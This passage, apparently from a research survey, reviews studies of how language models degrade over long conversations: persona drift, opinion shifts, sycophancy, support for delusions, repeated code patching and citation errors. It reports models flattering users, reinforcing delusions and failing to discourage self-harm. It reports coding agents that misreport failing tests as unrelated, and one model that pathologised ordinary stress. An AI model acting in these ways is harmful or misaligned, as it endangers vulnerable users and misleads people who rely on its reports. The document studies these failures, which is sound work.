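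Divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing in two tasks. In the first, the model rewrites a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points, in a formal tone and within a word limit, while the user pushes for a chattier style and personal anecdotes. In the second, the model plays a customer who talks to an automated service agent to achieve a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight.

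The evidence that a force pulls the model back is weaker. Readings that scatter at random around a fixed average would also produce a slope *b* of about −1, because a lower reading usually follows an unusually high one. For Llama 3.1 70B the slope was −1.05. The data support a plateau over these few turns but don't show what causes it. At the plateau, a judge model's average ratings of how well the simulated customers kept to their profile and goal were only between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 5. Some of the divergence is not drift, because Llama and GPT-4.1 write differently from the first turn.

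Conversation length cannot explain why Kawada found a decline and Dongre and colleagues found a plateau, because both studies stopped at about ten turns. The tasks differ in how many conditions the model has to meet. Kawada's user keeps adding them, whereas the rewriting rules are all given at the first turn and the customer's goal stays the same. The scoring also matters, because a model that breaks 5% of its conditions at every turn has a steady error rate, but the share of its plans with no errors falls as conditions accumulate. Finally, each rewrite starts from the same passage, so an overlong reply at turn three need not spoil turn four. When each answer depends on the last one, performance can collapse over 100 turns, as a later section shows.

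Neither team varied these features one at a time. A further experiment could stop adding conditions to Kawada's puzzles at turn five, let the conversation continue and see whether accuracy levels off. Until someone runs that test, the plateau applies best to tasks with few rules, all fixed at the start.

### What reminders do

Dongre and colleagues restated the goal to the simulated customers at turns four and seven. Average divergence fell by 7.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.5% for Qwen2 7B and 11.8% for Llama 3.1 70B. The judge's ratings rose more clearly, from 2.84 to 3.30, 2.86 to 3.38 and 2.69 to 3.42, respectively. In some runs the drift resumed after the reminder.

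The level the team estimated from the recurrence fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B, although they describe a consistent downward shift. With reminders, the slope for the 8B model was −2.44. Taken literally, this means that each departure from the level produces one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction at the next turn, so the divergence would swing more and more widely. Most likely, a few turns are too little data for the fit. The judge's ratings are better evidence that reminders helped.

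At every turn, Kawada's ledger method shows the model a full list of what it must respect. Used without any repair, the list had mixed results. Compared with answering directly, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about three percentage points and gpt-oss-120b's by about two, and raised gpt-oss-20b's by about two. Qwen3-32B improved from 41.1% to 56.9% on timetables but dropped from 35.6% to 24.0% on the matching puzzles. The list can take up to 3,000 tokens, and Kawada thinks it crowds out reasoning in smaller models.

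These results seem to conflict with those of Tack and colleagues, who found that recaps helped GPT-5.5. The results may differ because GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model, and because Tack's recaps were always correct, while Kawada's ledger could contain extraction errors.

### Measuring a change of character

Chat models have a default character, usually a polite and helpful assistant, but they can play many others. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) gives a way to measure the distance from that default inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

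The researchers first had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, analyst, ghost and prophet. As the model wrote, they recorded its *activations*, the numbers the network computes on the way to each token. They averaged these for each role and for the model's ordinary answers, then subtracted the average over all roles from the ordinary average to get a direction in the space of activations, which they call the *Assistant Axis*. A new reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual state.

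Moving a model's activations along the axis changes its behavior. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to take on an assigned role completely. Qwen, asked to be an economist, wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. A stronger push often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

Lu and colleagues then had stronger models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to their usual state when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it when users talked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or discussed the nature and self-awareness of AI. All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever model played the user.

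This movement depends on more than the length of the conversation. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. A request for a checklist or a technical explanation produces a reply near the model's default, wherever the previous reply fell. In one test, a prompt had made Qwen act as a broker of inside information for share trading. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its readings returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. A long emotional conversation may therefore move a model away from its default mainly because the user's messages keep asking for the same kind of reply.

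When Lu and colleagues gave a model a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next, the model's distance from its default assistant character in the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second. Models close to the default very rarely gave harmful answers. Distance is not itself harmful, however, since the roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the default. In a simulated conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen answered cautiously at first, but was replying "You're touching the edges of something real" by the time the user mentioned worried relatives.

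To prevent this, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*. Only when the reading on the axis falls below a chosen threshold does the software intervene, adding just enough of the assistant direction to bring the reading back up to it. Capping cut harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a bad character by nearly 60%, without lowering Qwen's and Llama's combined scores on four tests of ability. When they replayed the consciousness conversation with capping, Qwen stayed measured and no longer encouraged the user's theory.

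The method requires reading and altering a model's activations, which ordinary users of commercial chatbots can't do. None of the three models was among the strongest of its time or reasoned at length before answering, so the size of the effect in current products is unknown.

### Opinions that shift as text accumulates

A model's opinions can change during a conversation even if its manner stays the same. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, had them talk or read, and asked again. They also tested behavior by giving the models a task where the choice of tool implies a position. For example, a model that says it supports veganism may or may not pick a vegan restaurant.

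After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions. DeepSeek-V3.1 had changed 44.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 24.9% and gpt-oss-120b 24.4%. When the other model instead tried to persuade GPT-5 with information, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated positions. Its choices of action changed less often, in 40.6% of cases after debate and 43.3% after persuasion.

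Reading had a smaller effect. After the models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. After searching for material and writing a report, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers, which could easily be chance.

Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' stated positions changed early and then settled, but their choices of action kept shifting. Checking for drift by asking a model for its position could therefore miss part of it.

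A good argument should be able to change a model's answer, so not every change of position is a fault. The changes matter more on the safety questions, where one of the two debating models had been willing to answer a risky request and the other had refused. They also matter when users expect advice to stay the same from Monday to Friday and do not know that the text in between has changed it.

### Growing agreement with the user

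*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied how a user's conversation history affects this tendency. They had 38 American college students use a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 mini for two weeks, in one continuous conversation each. The students sent 90 messages on average, and the typical history was about 34,000 tokens long. Five models then gave advice on personal conflicts, with and without these histories, and a judge model checked whether they told the user about any wrongdoing.

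The largest increases in overly agreeable answers came from giving the model a *memory profile*, a summary of what the conversation revealed about the user. These answers rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 mini. For Llama 4 Scout, they rose by 25% with the full conversation and by 15% even with an artificial conversation unrelated to the user, but did not change significantly with the profile. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either the profile or the user's full conversation.

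A profile is far shorter than the conversation it summarizes, so for three of the models, information about the user seems to affect agreement more than the amount of text does. This kind of agreement may therefore persist in a new chat if the product carries the profile over.

### Going along with delusions

The most serious cases involve users who lose touch with reality. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) defines AI-associated psychosis as the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms in association with intensive or prolonged use of generative AI. It is not a recognized diagnosis. Nobody has yet established that chatbots cause the symptoms, but researchers can test how the models reply.

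*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 589 passages selected from the real chat logs of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. In each passage, which runs up to about 20 messages, the original chatbot, most often GPT-4o, had behaved harmfully or in other ways linked to delusions. Each tested model received the log up to a user message and wrote the next reply, which a judge model scored. The history always came from the real conversation, so the tested model never continued from replies it had written earlier in the test.

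Replies that promoted delusional ideas made up 15.6% of the total for GPT-5.4 and 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer and larger models were not always better. The share was 86.2% among the original replies, but comparing the models with that figure is unfair because the researchers had picked passages where things went wrong. When they ran GPT-4o itself again on the same passages, the share was 50.3%.

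Moore and colleagues tested the effect of length by placing more of the original conversation before the same passages. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also supported delusions more when the history was longer. The models may partly have been imitating earlier bad replies, since a longer history contains more of them. When the researchers controlled for that, each 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and expressions of closeness by about six, and lowered the rate of efforts to discourage harm by about four. They found no clear effect on flattery.

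This adds to the work of Lu and colleagues. The latest message may largely determine a reply, but the earlier history still made a difference here when the latest message was the same in the short and long versions. The size of that difference is uncertain because there were only 18 users and the judge agreed with human ratings 77.9% of the time.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent the same 30 messages to 15 models in late 2025. The messages, one per simulated day, come from a stressed and isolated user whose odd experiences grow into psychotic ideas involving the AI. Four psychology students judged when each model first treated the situation as a possible mental health problem.

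Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, Claude Opus 4.5 on day 5, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7, GPT-4o on day 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on day 26. DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5 did not do so on any of the 30 days. These four became more emotionally supportive as the user got worse, but kept engaging with the delusions.

Models that recognized the problem responded to it differently. Both versions of GPT-5.1 eventually discussed the user's state in clinical terms but never advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that advice on 28 of the 30 days, starting when the signs were still mild. Sterna and colleagues count this as a failure too, because it treats ordinary stress as illness and may push the user away. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation at the last message, using a type of product feature covered in a later section. Each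 model had only one conversation, and the scripted user ignored all advice, so the exact days mean little, but the difference between day 3 and never is harder to attribute to chance.

These users are distressed as well as deluded, and either could make a model behave worse. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by simulating each user in two 16-turn conversations, one with a delusion and one with only the distress. Its safety scores come from *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an earlier set of 16 simulated cases with 12 turns each.

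When the simulated user had a delusion, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported it in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. The smaller models also steered users with a delusion toward help less often. In the last four turns, when the simulated user spoke of suicide or of harming someone, OLMo-3-7B suggested getting help in 37.2% of its replies to users without a delusion and 8.3% of its replies to users with one. Yet when the researchers asked the models to assess the user's distress first, the models recognized it almost equally often whether or not the user had a delusion.

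The difference seems to build up over the conversation. The longer a model had accepted a deluded user's premises without challenge, the less likely it was to suggest help (a correlation of −0.44). When the user was distressed but not deluded, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.26. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that each unchallenged premise makes a later intervention harder. This resembles anchoring, except that the model holds to the user's false story instead of its own guess. The correlation cannot establish this mechanism, though, because a model that is bad at spotting delusions would both accept the premises and fail to suggest help.

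### Bringing the model back to reality

An ordinary recap of the conversation can do harm if it restates the user's false belief. When Aquilina and colleagues had the four open models summarize the conversation before each reply, the odds that the models suggested help fell by 39%. Asking the models to assess the user's distress did not reduce their support for delusions. Only one added step clearly reduced it, in which the model decided whether the user held a delusional belief and then wrote guidance for its own reply.

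Even this depends on recognizing the delusion. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the messages that contained delusions, while Llama 3.1 8B wrongly detected delusions in 62% of the messages that contained only distress.

In a pilot presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested whether correction has to be repeated (*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*). They simulated nine users for 12 turns under each of three policies. The system either applied a grounding intervention periodically, gave the model a safety-minded persona once, or did nothing. Two judge models, which did not see the instructions behind the conversations, scored each of the 27 conversations from −1 to 4 for how far the chatbot had endorsed unsupported beliefs.

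Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with doing nothing (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). It did no better than the single instruction; the two differed by 0.03 points, with an interval from 0.20 points lower to 0.18 higher. The judges may have had some clue to the policy, because a simple classifier identified it from the chatbot's wording 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. The pilot used nine synthetic users and no human raters. It provides some evidence for grounding a model in such conversations, but none yet that repeated grounding works better than one good instruction at the start.

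## Repeated patching that breaks what worked

People who write software with a chat model often paste in an error message and ask for a fix. If the fix fails, they paste the next error. Each failed attempt leaves a faulty program in the conversation history, usually with an explanation of why it should work.

### What a failed attempt does to the next one

Many coding tools automate this loop by testing the program, sending the model any failures and asking for a correction. The loop solves more problems than a single attempt, but it would do so even if the feedback were useless, because the model gets more tries.

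To separate the two effects, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested three small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short Python tasks, with up to eight retries per task. In one condition, the model saw only the original task on each retry. In the other three, it also saw its failed program, along with either a notice that the program was wrong, the test results, or the test results and an instruction to explain the fault in words before trying again.

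The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9% of the tasks when it never saw its failed program and 68.8% in each of the other three conditions. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 77.8% without seeing its failed program and between 70.9% and 74.3% when it saw it. The 7-billion-parameter model solved between 80.2% and 82.8% in all four conditions, and chance could explain the differences. The test results did not help models of any size measurably more than the bare notice did.

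When the models could see their last program, 33% to 68% of their retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when they could not. Adding correct solutions to other tasks made no measurable difference, so extra text alone does not explain the harm. The models are anchoring again, this time on a failed program instead of a wrong guess. The harm was smaller for stronger models, falling from 13.8 percentage points for the weakest model tested to 1.9 for the strongest. Verma thinks stronger models stick to their old attempts just as much, but that those attempts are closer to being right.

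For somewhat larger models, repair can even work better than independent attempts. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared up to four successive repairs with five independent attempts on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with independent attempts (79.9% against 76.8%). Llama 3.3 70B did better with repair (93.3% against 90.9%), as did Llama 4 Scout, and Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% with both methods. The comparison is imperfect because the repairs ran at a temperature of zero and the independent attempts at 0.8. Together, the two experiments suggest that an old attempt is a poor starting point mainly for a weak model, or for a strong one on a problem that is hard for it.

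### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, proposed a formula for when to stop patching. They assume that the effectiveness of repair falls exponentially with each attempt:

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ exp(−*λt*)

*E*(*t*) is the effectiveness at attempt *t*, *E*₀ is the initial effectiveness, and *λ* is the rate of decay. To find when effectiveness has fallen by *θ* percent, set *E*(*t*) to (100 − *θ*)/100 of *E*₀. The *E*₀ cancels, and taking logarithms gives

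*t*_θ = ln(100 / (100 − *θ*)) / *λ*

For DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, a model from 2024, Adnan and Kuhn estimated *λ* = 0.9692, which makes each attempt about 38% as effective as the one before. For an 80% loss of effectiveness, the formula gives ln 5 / 0.9692 = 1.609 / 0.9692 = 1.66, which they round up to two attempts. For a 50% loss, it gives 0.72, or one attempt.

They fitted the curve to 17 models on HumanEval, and 13 of the fits were excellent by their own standard. But the curve can fall even if the history does no harm. Suppose 100 programs need repair, and each attempt has a 60% chance of fixing each of the 50 easy ones and a 2% chance of fixing each of the 50 hard ones. The first attempt fixes about 31 of the 100. The second fixes about 13 of the remaining 69, or 19%, and the third fixes about 10% of what is left. The success rate has dropped by two thirds because most of the easy programs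 have already been fixed, although no program has become harder to fix. Verma saw returns diminish in the same way even when the models were not given their failed programs.

Adnan and Kuhn's restarts are better evidence. They cleared the conversation after *t*_θ attempts and gave the model only the original problem, keeping the total at six attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

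| Model | No restart | Restart at *θ* = 50 | Restart at *θ* = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
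| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |

With the earlier restart, Llama 3.1 8B solved 16 more problems and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 13 more. Codestral and Devstral each solved one fewer, although the paper's text describes an improvement for every model. A difference of one problem could easily be chance, and both models solved more problems with the later restart.

The results support restarting more than they support the formula. Six models did better with the earlier restart and three with the later one. Adnan and Kuhn did not test a simple rule such as "always restart after two failures", and they estimated the decay rates on the same problems they used to test the restarts.

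These results are now dated, because HumanEval problems are short and easy for current models, and most of the models tested were small even by 2025 standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, solved 93.9% of the problems on the first attempt and all of them within about two attempts, which left too few points to fit a curve. Adnan and Kuhn later published the work in a journal as *Measuring and mitigating debugging effectiveness decay in code language models*.

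### Repair by newer models

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to ten repairs in six setups for writing code, writing tests and translating between programming languages. The models were Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and the older GPT-4o mini. Most of the gains came from the first three or four repairs, and there was almost no gain after five to seven.

A repair achieves much more when it gives the model new information. Kiecker and colleagues tested two versions of one coding tool. The first repair raised the completion rate by 4.6% when the first prompt already contained the tests, and almost tenfold when the model received information about the tests only through error messages. Later repairs mostly repeat information the model already has, and they added little in both versions.

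In Arimbur's counts, the chance that a repair would work fell quickly over successive attempts. Seven models, the strongest of them Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed a combined 229 HumanEval problems at the first attempt. The first repair fixed 78 of these (34%), the second 21 of the remaining 151 (14%), the third 16 of 130 (12%) and the fourth 4 of 114 (4%). Models eventually fixed about 77% of the programs that used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran normally and gave a wrong answer. The error message includes the undefined name, but it is hard to tell from a wrong answer where the reasoning failed.

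Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 538 faulty Python programs. When the models had to find the fault themselves, most of the successful repairs again came in the first two rounds. After that, the models tended to make similar edits in the same places. In one case, Qwen3-Coder had a program that passed 30 of 99 tests. Two further rounds changed nothing, the third broke the program so that it passed none, and the next two didn't restore it.

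A user who misdiagnoses the fault can make this worse. Jaiswal and colleagues gave each model either a correct hint or a confident hint that blamed the wrong part of the program. GPT-5.3 Codex fixed 96% of the programs with the correct hint and 85% with the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 90% to 60%, and GLM-5's from 87% to 56%. Yet when asked separately whether the wrong hint identified the real fault, the models usually answered no.

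The researchers then took programs that a wrong hint had damaged, gave the models as many as five more wrong hints, and let them repair the code on their own. Most of these programs never recovered. Jaiswal and colleagues call the damage irrecoverable, but they did not compare the repairs with fresh attempts at the same problems, so a restart might have failed too. They also ran the models with little or no reasoning and capped each reply at 5,000 tokens. With more reasoning, several models reached the cap before writing any code, so those runs are little guide to how the models would do with enough tokens to finish.

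### New requests that break old features

So far the task has stayed the same from one attempt to the next. In real projects, people also keep asking for new features, and each addition can break an earlier one. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, measured this with 542 short Python tasks, each of which they turned into a conversation of eight turns. The model first writes a function. The user then asks it to

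- reject invalid inputs,
- accept numbers written as text,
- store results for reuse,
- add a new function,
- reorganize the code as a class,
- add logging and usage counts,
- speed up the main algorithm.

After every turn, the researchers reran the tests for the original function. Once the code had become a class, they changed only how the tests called it. The table shows the average percentage of these tests that still passed.

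| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 6 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 75.9 | 74.9 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.5 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.7 | 49.5 | 66.5 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 77.5 | 24.7 | 56.8 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 | 49.5 | 47.4 | 31.6 |

Depending on the model, the solutions to between 40% and 73% of the tasks passed fewer tests at the end than at the start. Even among tasks that a model had solved perfectly at turn 1, the solutions to between 46% and 82% later failed at least one test.

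Most of the damage came early, when the user asked for input checks and new kinds of input. Ma and colleagues write that no model showed a sustained recovery, but two temporarily regained a good deal. Qwen3-32B rose from 49.5% at turn 3 to 66.5% at turn 6 before falling again. All six models are from 2024 or 2025, so current ones probably lose less on tasks this short.

Four of the researchers each labelled the same 384 failures by cause. In 55.7% of them, new code conflicted with old code, and nearly all of these conflicts were of two kinds. In *over-guarding*, a new check rejects input that the program should accept. For example, a function that sums a list of numbers returns 0 for an empty list, as it should, until the model adds a check that treats an empty list as an error. In a *semantic collision*, new logic contradicts the old logic. For example, a function that counts the characters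 in a text returns 3 for "007". If the model then makes the function convert numbers written as text, "007" becomes 7 and the function returns 1.

Less often, in 21.1% of the cases, the model had forgotten all or part of an earlier requirement. Another 10.7% were failures of accumulation, mostly code that had grown too long for the model to write without making syntax errors or stopping early. The remaining 12.5% were mistakes from the first turn.

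### Checking each change against earlier tests

To test whether forgetting old requirements causes most of the problem, Ma and colleagues added a list of all earlier requests to each new one, using the strongest and weakest of their six models. They compared this with what they call a *verification gate*, which reruns the original tests after each turn. If fewer tests pass than before, the gate rejects the new code and sends the model the last passing version, the number of failed tests and the current request. The model gets one retry, which the gate keeps if it passes at least as many tests as the rejected code.

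| | DeepSeek-V3: tests passed at turn 8 | DeepSeek-V3: tasks with losses | Llama 3.1 8B: tests passed at turn 8 | Llama 3.1 8B: tasks with losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 75.8% | 43.2% | 31.6% | 72.9% |
| Restated requests | 80.1% | 36.7% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Verification gate | 87.9% | 12.5% | 47.3% | 54.8% |
| Both | 87.0% | 13.8% | 42.3% | 59.4% |

Restating the requests helped both models a little, but part of DeepSeek-V3's gain was luck, because its run with recaps happened to start at 91.2% instead of 87.6%, before the first recap. From the first turn to the last, it lost 11.1 points with recaps, 11.8 without them, and only 3.2 with the gate.

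The difference arises because a recap can restore forgotten requirements, but most of the failures did not involve forgetting. The model wrote an input check that conflicted with the old behavior, presumably without detecting the conflict, and only running the old tests exposes the mistake. The gate also lets the model start its next attempt from working code instead of the broken version.

The gain is somewhat overstated because the gate used the same tests that produced the final score. Those tests also cover only the original behavior, so a retry that left out the new feature could pass them. A real project would need tests for each new feature as well.

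Coding agents can run tests themselves, but they often misread the results. *FeatureArc* (2026) followed agents through a series of changes to the same software. In 94.9% of the stages that came after a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and fixed it in 34 of them. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with failing tests, the agent called the failure unrelated or said it had been there before. This is a good reason to let a program, rather than the agent, decide whether a failed test blocks the change.

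### When the user objects

Without tests, a user can only say that something looks wrong. Linguists use the term *repair* for the way speakers sort out such trouble. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß studied how five models respond to repair. They gave the models about 5,100 school math questions, roughly half of which had no answer because information was missing or absurd. They then followed up with "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer quoted back, or "Shouldn't it be 36?", where 36 was always wrong.

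On the answerable questions, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept at least 97% of their correct answers whichever way the user objected. A version of Llama 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 kept only 57% to 69%. Mistral 7B kept 92% when the user quoted its answer back, but about 63% after the other two objections.

The models that tended to keep their correct answers also tended to keep their incorrect ones. GPT-4o kept more than 70% of its incorrect answers and Phi-4 kept at least 75%, and both rarely switched from an incorrect answer to a correct one. The DeepSeek-trained model changed its answers more readily, which corrected 62% to 70% of its mistakes on answerable questions but also led it to abandon correct answers.

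In the paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wavered mainly on questions that had no answer. After a neutral objection, it withdrew 34% to 46% of its invented answers. When the user suggested 36 as the answer, it withdrew only 13% and often switched to another wrong answer, in many cases 36.

These objections contained no new facts, unlike the explicit corrections that strong 2026 models usually accept in experiments by Tack and colleagues. The response to a bare "that's still wrong" mostly shows how readily the model changes its answer. The model may change the code without improving it, or defend code that is still wrong. A failing input with the expected result at least lets the user check the next attempt, although Verma found that small models made little use of such details.

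### Loops as a warning sign

Repeated patching leaves traces that a simple program could count. The same error returns after a fix, an edit undoes an earlier one, successive versions of the code are nearly identical, or an agent keeps reading the same files. A model may also apologize again and again.

Such a count can mislead. In the experiments of Jaiswal and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder wrote three programs in a row that passed the same 68 of 114 tests and gave the same wrong output. Its next version swapped two branches and passed all 114 tests. On another problem, it submitted practically the same program six times and failed every test each time. An alarm after the third identical result would have stopped both runs, but it would have been a false alarm in the first run.

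Errors that keep changing also don't reliably show whether a model will solve a problem. Arimbur describes a problem on which Llama 4 Maverick went from a wrong answer to an undefined name, back to wrong answers, and finally to a program that never finished. On another problem, Llama 4 Scout went from a type error to a wrong answer and back to a type error, then solved it.

Researchers have compared some of these signs with outcomes over many runs. In Arimbur's counts, the chance of success varied with both the number of failed repairs and the type of error. For agents, *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) searched for sequences of four actions that are more common in failed runs than in successful ones, and *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) provides ready-made detectors for circular searching and repeated reading. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that longer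 and more variable runs often fail. None of these studies tested whether repeated apologies predict a run's outcome.

A sign can be linked to failure without being useful. Hard problems cause more loops and more failures, so a loop counter may only be detecting hard problems, on which a restart would fail too. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) raises this objection against failure prediction for coding agents in general. It recommends computing the AUC among runs on the same problem, where difficulty is equal, and judging an alarm by whether the retry that follows it succeeds. The same applies to the trained monitors covered in a later section.

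When an agent starts to repeat itself, the mistake it needs to undo may have come well before the first failed patch. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by agents built on seven leading models. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and visible signs of failure typically followed about ten steps later.

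## Unsupported claims that later turns build on

A false statement about a law or a medical guideline doesn't trigger an error message or a failing test, as a mistake in a program can, so later turns can build on it until somebody looks it up.

Suppose a tenant who moved out on May 1 asks a model how long the landlord has to return the deposit. The model answers 30 days and cites a statute. The tenant asks for a letter, and the model writes that the deadline passed on May 31. On June 10 the tenant asks what interest is due, and the model calculates ten days' worth. If the statute allows 60 days, nothing is overdue and all three replies are wrong. Only the first reply has a citation that someone could check, and by the third turn nobody mentions the 30-day limit that the calculation depends on.

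*MM-Snowball* (2026) builds test dialogues about images in much the same way. In the third turn, the user asks a question that assumes the picture contains an object it doesn't. In the fourth, the user refers to the object only as "it" or "they", and in the fifth, the user asks about causes or comparisons that depend on it. An attacker plants the false premise in these dialogues, but agents also invent their own. *Hallucination* is the usual word for plausible output with no basis, and *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) uses *planning hallucination* for cases where an agent makes up a premise while planning and then reasons or acts on it. An agent can also call the right tool but misread the result, then base its next steps on something the tool never returned.

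### Missing sources and real sources that do not support the claim

A citation can fail in two ways. In a *reference failure*, its details match no real document. In a *content failure*, the source is real but does not support the claim.

Web search reduces citation errors but does not eliminate them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with search still fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. In biomedicine, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found that almost every citation led to a real record, but 15.9% of the real citations did not support the claim. The model that judged support read only titles and abstracts, so it may have rejected some claims that the full paper supports. A real paper attached to the wrong claim can do more harm than an invented one, because a reader who follows the link and finds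 a paper is more likely to trust the claim.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined citations in long research reports by 14 models. The links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three qualities tested, and it got worse when the models searched more.

An agent that runs experiments may also report a figure that appears in its logs but measures something else. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which traces the numbers in AI-written papers back to logged results, describes logs with thousands of entries, many of which contain the same value for different quantities. A checker therefore has to establish which entry the sentence is about, not just that the number appears somewhere in the log.

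### How HalluHard checks a conversation

HalluHard, a test from February 2026, checks for both kinds of failure in three-turn conversations. Each conversation opens with one of 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines or coding. After each of the first two answers, a language model playing the user reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. The tested model is instructed to cite a source wherever it relies on one.

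For the three subjects other than coding, the check has four steps:

1. A model extracts the claims that the answer attaches to a citation, and the software samples up to five per answer.
2. The judge searches the web for each cited source and compares details such as title, year and page numbers.
3. It retrieves the full text where it can, including PDF files, and looks for the passage that should support the claim.
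4. It gives one verdict on the reference and another on the content.

The hallucination rate is

*H* = (claims that fail either check / claims checked) × 100%

In coding, the judge reads the whole answer and looks for nonexistent packages, wrong installation instructions, and functions that do not exist or do not work as described. Any of these faults fails the answer, and *H* is the share of answers that fail. The coding rates are therefore not comparable with the others. A legal answer with two wrong claims out of five sampled has a rate of 40%, but a program with one invented function among forty correct ones counts as a complete failure.

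The judge rejects claims that the source only partly supports, and it once failed a reference because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645. But when a technical problem keeps it from opening a source, it does not count the claim as a hallucination, which lowers the measured hallucination rate.

The judge agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% on content, across about 120 claims from ten research answers. A human who reviewed 100 legal claims agreed with 94% of the judge's reference verdicts and 86% of its content verdicts. This second comparison is weaker because the human confirmed or rejected verdicts the judge had already given. Most disagreements about content were over how closely a paraphrase must follow the source, and the human annotators also disagreed with each other about this.

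### What web search fixes

The table shows the hallucination rates of two leading models from late 2025, with and without web search.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
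| The same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

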